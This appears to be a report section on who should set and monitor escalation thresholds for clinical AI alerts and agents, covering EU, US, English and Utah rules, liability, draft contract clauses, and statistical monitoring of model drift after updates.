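A company can require approval for every agent payment above $500 because it controls its own payment system. A hospital that wants to change the threshold in a medical product may have less freedom, because the law can treat a large enough change as a new product. The main rules in the EU, the US and England give the developer and the deployer duties that limit what each can choose, but none specifies which party must choose an escalation threshold, so contracts have to settle the rest.

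### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider". The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or sorts emergency patients by urgency, and many AI medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build an oversight measure into the product or identify one for the deployer to put in place. An escalation threshold could be either. Articles 13 and 15 require the provider's instructions to state how accurate the system is, what its known limits are and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Neither article mentions the cost ratio behind a default threshold.

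Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system and report risks to the provider. If the instructions fix the threshold, the deployer has to keep to it. If they tell the deployer to choose one based on local results, the deployer also has to do the work needed to make that choice.

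Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, or makes a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it when it first assessed the system against the Act, and if it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

Suppose a developer assessed its sepsis alert at thresholds from 10 to 40. A hospital that lowers the threshold from 25 to 14 stays within the plan. Raising it to 60 to reduce alerts may be a substantial modification, because the system might no longer be as accurate as the instructions state. If so, the hospital would take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management, which few hospitals could carry out.

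The developer therefore largely determines how much freedom the deployer has when it chooses which thresholds to assess. A narrow range requires less testing but could exclude settings that some hospitals need. Hospitals using Epic's second model needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. A credit-scoring system would come under the first date, and a sepsis alert that is a medical device probably under the second. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus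 on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the deployer's duties as well as the provider's.

The amendments may also make it easier to check thresholds for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A deployer needs to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

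### When an alert is a medical device in the US

US law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
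2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

Software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and sends an alert fails the third or fourth criterion, so the FDA counts it as a device. A nurse who has to respond at once is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The FDA also warns of automation bias, or overreliance on software, which can lead people to miss a problem because the software didn't alert them. A higher threshold means fewer alerts, so there are more chances for that error to occur.

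How software is regulated can depend more on the time frame of its prediction than on the condition it predicts. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of a future heart problem from routine information, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts a problem within 24 hours. It similarly distinguishes between estimating the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant, to help with planning, and predicting death in hospital to prompt an immediate escalation of care. Stanford's model, which prompted conversations with patients at risk of dying within a year, might therefore face lighter rules than an equally accurate sepsis alert.

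The guidance helps determine whether a developer needs FDA review, but it does not specify who sets the threshold after a hospital buys the product.

### Changing the threshold of a cleared device

The simplest case is a device that the FDA has cleared with several settings, such as the five operating points for Annalise's collapsed-lung software. A hospital can use any of them if the product supports switching between them. The developer needs a new clearance to add a sixth if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new threshold could easily do that because it changes how many patients the device misses.

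The rules are less clear for hospitals. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so a doctor can examine a patient with a score of 20 even if the product alerts only at 25. Changing the product to alert at 20 is riskier, because federal rules give a manufacturer's duties to anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. It is unclear when an unapproved threshold would count as such a change, so a hospital should ask the developer or the FDA before trying one.

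Since late 2022, US law has allowed developers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, their risks and how the developer will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. FDA guidance allows for changes that differ between sites, so a plan could let a developer set each hospital's threshold anywhere from 10 to 40 if a local test showed that the threshold caught enough cases. But only the developer can submit the plan, and it may see little reason to do so unless customers ask.

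### Discrimination and disclosure in US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. A 2024 rule extended the ban to decision-support tools. It requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that they lead to discrimination.

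The duty falls on the hospital even if the developer chose the threshold. At Tufts, the same threshold caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases among younger patients than among older ones. That difference may be lawful, but a hospital that had never looked for it would struggle to show it had made reasonable efforts.

Hospitals need information from developers to look for such differences. Another 2024 rule required makers of certified health-record software to disclose how they had developed and tested the predictive tools they supply, including tests for fairness. The US health department proposed removing those requirements in December 2025. A hospital that wants the information should require it in the contract.

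### England's paired safety standards

England comes closest to formally dividing the work. DCB0129 is a clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 is its counterpart for health organisations that use the software. Each requires a hazard log, a written argument that the system is safe enough, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

A developer following DCB0129 might record that a high threshold could delay treatment for sepsis, and that each hospital needs to test the default threshold locally. Under DCB0160, the hospital would record its test results, the threshold it chose, and what staff will do for patients who score below it. Neither standard sets the threshold, but a hospital that kept the default without testing it would have to explain why this was safe for its own patients.

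The system works only if the two logs connect. If the developer relies on local testing in its log and the hospital relies on the developer's tests in its own, both logs may look complete even though nobody has tested the threshold at that hospital.

### Who answers for a missed case

Liability for negligence generally depends on whether someone who owed the patient a duty took reasonable care. Control over the threshold matters because it affects what each party could have done to prevent the harm. The details vary by country and US state, but the table shows which party would usually have the most to justify.

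| What went wrong | Party with most to explain |
|---|---|
| The model ranked patients much less well than the developer had stated | Developer |
| The developer fixed a threshold that it knew was unsuitable for this kind of hospital | Developer |
| An update changed the scores and the developer gave no warning | Developer |
| The hospital raised an adjustable threshold without testing it | Hospital |
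| An alert appeared, but the nurse had 40 others to answer | Hospital |
| The hospital chose a tested threshold for good reasons, and the patient scored just below it | Perhaps nobody |

The last row is important because almost any useful threshold misses some patients, so a miss alone does not show that anyone was careless. The hospital's best defence is a record of the cost ratio, test results and staffing that led to its choice. But that record could also help the patient's lawyer, because a hospital that records both the threshold it wants and the higher one it can staff has admitted that it leaves some patients unflagged for lack of nurses. It should still keep the record, since the shortage exists whether or not the hospital writes it down.

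The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold developers responsible. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, so a developer that knows many customers never change the default threshold will find it hard to argue that a dangerous default was only a suggestion.

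If a defective model and a threshold that the hospital set carelessly together harm a patient, the patient can still claim the full amount from the developer, which may then seek a share from the hospital. The hospital can also count as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the developer's control and puts it back into use. This gives hospitals another reason to keep the threshold within a range that the developer has approved in writing.

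Contracts can move the cost again. A developer may cap what it owes the hospital at the price of the software, or require an indemnity, under which the hospital covers the developer's losses from a patient's claim. The directive stops a developer from limiting by contract what it owes an injured patient, but does not by itself stop it from recovering that money from the hospital. A hospital that signs a broad indemnity could therefore pay for harm caused by a default it could not change, and the developer would have less reason to test that default.

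### Who sets the rules in Utah's prescription pilot

Utah put a division of authority into a contract with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctronic both built the system and runs the service, and its own doctors receive the escalated cases. No independent deployer checks the developer's threshold, so any outside check has to come from the state, pharmacists or patients.

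The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) incorporates safety rules that Doctronic proposed. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It requires the AI to refer a case to a physician when information conflicts, when the patient may have a complication from the medicine, or when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds". It does not define complexity or give the thresholds. Medical Economics (2026) lists more concrete triggers, such as worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions.

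| Party | Power over escalation under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | Wrote the automatic triggers |
| State AI office | Can approve written amendments, impose further safeguards and end the agreement at any time |
| Pharmacist | Can send any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician |
| Patient | Can ask for a physician at any point |

Pharmacists' and patients' powers are valuable because they do not depend on the software's confidence. No confidence threshold will catch an error the AI makes with high confidence, but a pharmacist might. The state has broad powers, but it is difficult to judge a threshold without a number.

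The agreement also reduces human review in stages. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reaches one. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The stages depend on the number of patients, and the agreement sets no minimum rate at which physicians must agree with the AI. Even if physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

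About three months after its January 2026 launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported between the AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

The state's Medical Licensing Board nevertheless recommended suspending the pilot in a letter of 20 April (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). The board thought it should have been consulted, but the state declined to end the programme (KSL, *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That reasonably addressed the immediate safety concern, but the escalation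 rules matter most once that review ends. The federal government may not provide a second check, since the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

The agreement mostly assigns liability to the party that controls the system. Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring it, and patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have. The agreement protects a doctor who is only the named prescriber from professional discipline for relying on the AI, but not from a patient's lawsuit. Doctronic also indemnifies the state office, which can change the safety rules but would not bear the cost of approving bad ones.

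Utah has since gone further. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. On 24 November, the state posted a draft law for its 2027 session, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes:

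| Class | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Assistive | Takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides |
| Directive | Acts before a provider's review, under an approved written protocol |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review |

Review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates each specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, checking 5% to 10% of renewals afterwards would not count. The company would be liable as a healthcare provider and would have no protection from malpractice claims. For a directive system, the written protocol would be a natural place to state the escalation threshold, and whoever approves the protocol would then share control over the threshold.

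### What prescribing clinicians want

Doctronic wrote its own escalation triggers, an arrangement that few clinicians seem to support. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines. Only 5.3% chose AI companies when asked who should have primary responsibility for setting the confidence threshold at which an AI agent escalates.

No party had a majority. An outside body was the choice of 59.5% of respondents: a regulator, a regulator with adjustment by clinicians, an independent clinical board, or a group that includes patients. About 35% chose hospitals, the reviewing clinician or another answer, so respondents did not favour the deployer either. But the question asked about one overall responsibility, so someone who wanted a regulator to limit the error rate and a hospital to choose a threshold within that limit would have had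 to write in an answer.

The clinicians agreed more about the need for escalation. Of those who answered, 67.4% would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a mechanism that sends cases to a clinician when calibrated confidence is too low. The clinicians also rated the safety of two agents on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent that never escalates. The agent with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71, and the one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06. They considered a threshold based on unreliable confidence less safe than no threshold, perhaps because it would offer false reassurance.

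Even a reliable mechanism might not win their support. Only 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk medicines without a clinician's approval for patients with no complex conditions. For new prescriptions, support was 5% or less.

LaRocco and colleagues then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI agent had prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5 in four versions of the story.

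| | Agent had low confidence | Agent had high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did not escalate | Organisations rated more responsible than individuals | Same, with the AI company's rating 0.29 points higher |
| Agent escalated and the clinician agreed with it | Organisations still rated more responsible, but by a smaller margin | Organisations rated more responsible, with the clinician's rating 0.16 points lower |

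The organisations were the AI company, the regulator and the health system, and the individuals were the clinician and the patient. Patients received the lowest ratings throughout, even though they had consented to the AI.

Respondents blamed the company slightly more when its agent was confidently wrong than when it was unsure and prescribed anyway, even though a better threshold would have stopped only the unsure prescription. Both differences in the right-hand column are small and come from exploratory comparisons.

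LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing liability by the reason for the agent's uncertainty. If several drugs are reasonable and the evidence does not favour one, responsibility would rest mainly with the clinician who makes the final choice. If the patient is unlike those in the training data, it would rest mainly with the developer. The clinicians also wanted different information in the two situations. When several drugs were reasonable, 71.0% wanted a comparison of the options. When the patient was unusual, 46.9% wanted to see only the patient's data, up from 15.3%. But many real cases would involve both kinds of uncertainty, so courts would find the distinction hard to apply.

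Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that people with negative views were more likely to reply. The survey was also about agents that prescribe medicines. Clinicians may be more willing to let a hospital choose the threshold for a sepsis alert, because doctors and nurses still see the patients the alert does not flag.

### Three layers of alarm settings

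Hospitals already share control over thresholds on equipment such as heart monitors. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, distinguishes settings stored by the manufacturer, the organisation responsible for the equipment and the operator. The values in the table are invented, and the last column applies the same three-way division to a sepsis score.

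| Who sets it | Heart-rate alarm | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or developer | Default of 120 beats a minute, adjustable from 100 to 200 | Default of 25, adjustable from 10 to 40 |
| Hospital | 130 for one ward | 18 for all wards, after a local test |
| Nurse or doctor | 140 for a patient whose heart rate is usually high | 12 for a patient with a weak immune system |

The standard lets hospitals prevent staff from overwriting the stored settings. It also requires manufacturers to warn that different settings on similar equipment in the same area can be hazardous, and that an extreme limit can make an alarm useless. The same warnings would suit AI alerts. A nurse who moves between two wards could easily assume silence means the same thing on both, even if one has a much higher threshold.

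The comparison with heart monitors is limited because a sepsis score of 25, unlike a heart rate of 130, does not mean the same thing at every hospital or after every software update. A developer should therefore define the permitted range partly by results, for example by requiring a threshold to catch at least half of the cases in a local test. Staff can also see why one patient needs a different heart-rate limit, whereas the radiologists in Denmark and Kenya found it hard to predict what a new AI threshold would do. Individual staff should probably have less freedom to change AI thresholds than heart-monitor limits, at least until the software can show them the likely effect.

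### Clauses for a contract

These draft clauses apply the layered model to a hospital buying a sepsis alert with a default threshold of 25. The numbers are examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording to local law.

1. The hospital chooses the threshold, within a range of 10 to 40. For each change, its clinical safety committee records the reasons, the cost ratio, and the missed cases and alerts it expects.
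2. Before the hospital signs, the developer discloses the definition of sepsis it used, all the external test results it knows of, and the cost ratio and staffing it assumed when it chose the default.
3. The developer lets the hospital export every score with its time. The model runs silently until the hospital has recorded at least 60 sepsis cases.
4. The developer gives 60 days' notice before changing the model, its inputs or its scores, and compares the old and new versions on the hospital's records. It may suspend alerts immediately if they become unsafe.
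5. If the hospital asks for a threshold outside the range, the developer replies within 30 days and states whether the change needs a regulator's approval.
6. The hospital provides enough staff to answer the alerts it expects at its chosen threshold, and tells the developer about serious missed cases.
7. The developer bears losses caused by a defective model, false or missing information under clause 2, or a change that breaches clause 4. The hospital bears losses caused by a careless choice of threshold or a failure to answer alerts. If both contributed, each pays in proportion to its share of the fault.
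8. Nothing in this contract limits a patient's claim against either party.
9. The hospital may turn off the alerts at any time without paying a penalty, and keeps its records of scores, alerts and thresholds if the contract ends.

Clause 3 requires 60 cases because that is enough to estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. A small hospital that would take too long to collect 60 cases could agree to start with a threshold from similar hospitals.

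A hospital without data scientists would also need a different first clause. The developer could test the model on the hospital's past records and recommend a threshold, using a cost ratio that the hospital's clinicians chose. Clause 7 should then make the developer responsible for mistakes in that calculation. The hospital would pay for the extra work but would no longer accept liability for a choice it was not equipped to make.

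For an AI agent that gives no score, clause 1 would list the actions that need a person's approval, such as large payments. Clause 4 would matter even more, because changing the language model can change the implicit threshold.

A large hospital group could probably negotiate most of these terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the developer's standard contract. Small hospitals could bargain as a group, or a regulator could require a few of the clauses in every contract. Clauses 2, 4 and 8 would be the best candidates, because a hospital needs the information in clauses 2 and 4 to choose a threshold sensibly, and clause 8 protects patients, who have no part in the negotiation.

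## Reviewing the threshold when the system or the cases change

A hospital has to keep checking its threshold even after testing it and signing a good contract. The same threshold can produce different rates of misses and false alarms if the mix of patients changes, the developer updates the model, or staff respond to alerts in ways that change the recorded outcomes.

### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

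*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model through early 2020, using a fixed threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| Time from each health system's first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
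| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. In the first week, the total number of alerts fell slightly because there were fewer patients, but the share of patients with an alert was already rising. A manager who watched only the total would have noticed the change later.

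Between three and four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the nurses' complaints led to a pause. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's own committee for clinical AI made the decision.

They describe the extra alerts as spurious, because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. If most were right, a hospital short of nurses could have raised the threshold. But if a score of 6 no longer meant the same risk, the hospital could not have used the old test results to choose a new threshold, and turning off the alerts was safer.

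### A software upgrade on mammography machines

A change in equipment can have the same effect as a change in patients. In a study published in 2023, researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a breast-screening system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 sets of mammograms taken in north-east Scotland from 2016 to 2019. At the developer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

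The developer used local cases to calculate a higher threshold. The researchers then plotted the recall rate by month and found a sudden jump on four of the five machines. The image files showed that each jump followed an upgrade to the machine's own software.

| | Monthly recall rate before the upgrade | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, same threshold throughout | 8% to 13% | 24% to 39% |
| First radiologist | 4% to 7% | 3% to 8% |

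Mia itself had not changed. The cause was easier to find because the machines received the upgrade at different times. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once.

The developer then supplied two thresholds, 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for later ones. On the cases not used to set them, these thresholds cut the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. Mia would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, compared with 298 at the preset threshold. The change would have avoided more than 760 recalls for each additional cancer missed.

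No woman was affected, because Mia was reading old images. In live use, the screening service would have known the date of the upgrade but might not have expected it to matter. The developer could calculate new thresholds, but only with the service's images and outcomes. The researchers doubted that many centres had enough data or expertise to do this themselves.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a later test on current patients. The researchers ran Google's system silently at 12 London sites, with thresholds based on older images. After two weeks, its recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers could not wait years for cancer outcomes, so they used the recall rate to choose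 new thresholds. One service then met the target of no more than two percentage points above the human rate, but the other was still more than five points above it. The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Updates to the model

*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a tuberculosis screening product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one.

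| Version and threshold | Tuberculosis cases flagged (of 280) | False alarms (of 2,428) |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 253 | 1,315 |
| New version, 0.217 | 270 | 1,868 |
| New version, 0.480 | 253 | 1,380 |

A programme that installed the update without changing its threshold would have sent 33 more people without tuberculosis for laboratory tests for each extra case it found. With the threshold reset, the new version performed about as well as the old one. The new version's AUROC was higher (0.78 compared with 0.76), but most of the improvement was at thresholds too high for screening.

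Scores can also fall between versions. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* found that the threshold for catching 90% of tuberculosis cases fell from 62 to 50 between two versions of another product, CAD4TB. A programme that stayed at 62 would have missed more cases. Staff may not notice an update that reduces their work, although they are likely to complain about one that adds to it.

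An update can change which cases a system flags even if the alert rate stays steady. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening exams. The share of exams given the top score rose only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the share of those top-scoring exams with a cancer found at screening went from 5.4% to 5.5%. But the new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it.

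### When alerts change the outcomes

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients on a ward. During the silent run, 40 of the flagged patients deteriorate. Once staff can see the alerts, they treat those patients early and prevent half of the deteriorations.

| | Silent run | Alerts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
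| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is as good as before and the patients are better off, but both measures have fallen. A manager who raised the threshold because of the lower PPV would remove alerts that were preventing harm.

Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When the alerts led staff to treat an extra 16% of patients, the measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and the measured PPV about 65% below. Their correction adds back the prevented cases. On the invented ward, adding the 20 prevented cases to the 20 observed ones restores the PPV to 40%.

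The correction worked in the simulations, but a hospital would have to estimate how many cases treatment had prevented. That requires a fair comparison of treated and untreated patients, and the hospital can't be sure it has accounted for every difference between them. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would not suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes. Hiding some alerts at random, as MetroHealth did in its trial, gives a more direct estimate, but Ansari and colleagues think hiding alerts becomes harder to justify once staff rely on them.

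The share of unflagged patients who deteriorate is the same in both columns. Ansari and colleagues show that this holds whenever the model affects care only through its alerts, so these patients are especially useful for monitoring.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is by prompting the tests that confirm a case, as may have happened in Houston. Illnesses in unflagged patients are less likely to be recorded. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a tuberculosis project in the Philippines that estimated it would miss 4.4% of cases at one threshold and 10.0% at a higher one. Neither figure is reliable, because most people below the threshold never had a laboratory test.

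A model's measured performance can even improve because the model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients whom a model expects to die soon. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy. Without it they die sooner, and the model's AUROC rises. A hospital therefore can't interpret a change in AUROC without knowing how staff used the predictions.

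### A monitoring procedure

A hospital can monitor its threshold with three measurements.

1. Each week, it counts the alerts and the share of patients flagged, separately for each ward, type of equipment and software version.
2. Each month, it checks what happened to the flagged patients and calculates the PPV.
3. Each quarter, it checks a random sample of unflagged patients for missed cases.

The weekly count needs a range for normal variation. If a hospital scores 1,000 new patients a week and usually flags 9%, chance alone will keep the rate between about 7% and 11% in most weeks. With 200 patients a week, the range is about 5% to 13%, so a lasting rise to 11% would be hard to see in any one week. The hospital can add up the extra alerts over time. After ten weeks at 11%, a hospital with 200 patients a week would have about 40 more alerts than expected, and chance would seldom produce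 more than 25 extra. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a service that monitors chest X-ray software and uses charts of this kind to detect both too many findings and too few.

Outcomes can take much longer to arrive. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well it predicts survival at five days, as an early warning.

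The three measurements are more informative together. The table gives the first explanation to investigate for each pattern.

| Alert rate | PPV | Misses among unflagged patients | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Steady | More patients are seriously ill, and staff may need help |
| Up | Down | Steady or down | Scores have risen, and the threshold may be too low |
| Down | Up | Up | Scores have fallen, and the threshold may be too high |
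| Steady | Down | Steady | Treatment may be preventing the predicted outcomes |
| Steady | Down | Up | The model ranks patients less well, which a new threshold won't fix |

### How many unflagged cases to check

If a hospital checks 300 unflagged patients and finds no missed cases, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, each patient has a 99% chance of not being a missed case, so the chance of finding none among 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A rate much above 1% would probably have produced at least one miss.

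A hospital that finds no misses among n patients can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. It would need about 600 patients with no misses to rule out a miss rate of 0.5%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

Whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on how many patients the system leaves unflagged. In the Tufts test by Tuttle and colleagues, at a threshold of 25, the model flagged about 650 sepsis cases and left about 27,500 hospital visits and stays unflagged. If 1% of those unflagged visits and stays involved sepsis, the model would have missed 275 cases, or about 30% of all sepsis cases. Finding no misses among 300 unflagged visits and stays would therefore show only that sensitivity was probably above 70%.

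The actual miss rate at Tufts was about 1.5%. The table shows how well the hospital could have estimated that rate from samples of different sizes, assuming it already knew the outcome of every flagged case.

| Unflagged cases checked | Misses a typical sample would contain | 95% range for the miss rate | Corresponding sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 | 0.4% to 3.4% | 41% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.8% to 2.5% | 49% to 74% |
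| 3,000 | 44 | 1.1% to 2.0% | 55% to 69% |

A sample of 300 could reveal a very large fall in sensitivity, but not a fall from 62% to 50%. If a computer can apply the definition of sepsis to every record, the hospital can count all the misses without sampling. Where an expert has to read each X-ray or chart, 3,000 checks may be too expensive.

The hospital can save some work by checking a larger share of the patients just below the threshold, where misses are more common, and weighting the results to match the whole unflagged group. Suppose 4,000 unflagged patients have scores near the threshold and a miss rate of 7%, while the other 23,000 have a rate of 0.5%. Checking 500 from each group estimates the overall miss rate about as precisely as checking 1,430 at random.

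*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) suggests reviewing known safety incidents and cases where radiologists disagreed with the software. Those reviews can show what kinds of errors occur, but they can't replace a random sample for estimating the miss rate, because they leave out the cases that everyone overlooked.

### Who monitors, who gives notice and who can stop the alerts

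Only the deployer can see which unflagged patients became ill, whether staff ignore the alerts, and when a ward gets new equipment. But *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a survey in which just 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024.

Only the developer can compare alert rates across all its customers. If rates jump at 20 hospitals in the week of an update, the update is the likely cause, whereas a jump at one hospital suggests a local change. The developer needs regular counts from its customers for this, but not patients' records. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes periodic retesting in which manufacturers never see patient data and hospitals never see the software's code. Devices with stable results would need testing less often.

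The draft contract already requires notice of an update and a comparison of the two versions on the hospital's records. The developer should also give each deployer:

- the new version number and the installation date
- the new thresholds that match the old sensitivity and the old alert rate in the developer's tests
- a period in which both versions run on local cases, with only the old one producing alerts
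- a way to return to the old version

Codlin and colleagues found that developers had given tuberculosis programmes little such guidance. In their test, a programme that knew a threshold of 0.480 was the new equivalent of 0.217 would have avoided 488 false alarms. The equivalent may differ elsewhere, so deployers should still check it locally. They should also tell the developer about new scanners, laboratory tests or record software, since the developer may know from other customers how those changes affect the scores.

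Some updates, such as a fix for a fault that hides alerts, can't wait for a long trial. The developer should install the fix, tell every site at once and help each one check its alert rate over the following days.

Under the draft contract, either party can stop the alerts, but the hospital also has to decide which of its staff can do so. Awais and Rehman recommend naming in advance who reviews a model's performance and who can pause it. A hospital could let the senior nurse on duty pause alerts for one shift and have its AI committee decide the next day whether to resume them. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting limits beforehand, one that triggers an investigation and another that can stop the system. A developer that suspends alerts must tell staff immediately, or they may think a lack of alerts means their patients are well.

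Suspending the software is harder when it has replaced a person. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, using AI as the second reader of mammograms cut the number of human readings, not counting those done to settle disagreements, from 249,916 to 133,943. If a service working that way had to switch off the AI, its staff would have 87% more of these readings to do. Before the AI takes over, the service needs a plan for finding the extra readers. Otherwise it may keep using a faulty threshold to avoid a backlog.
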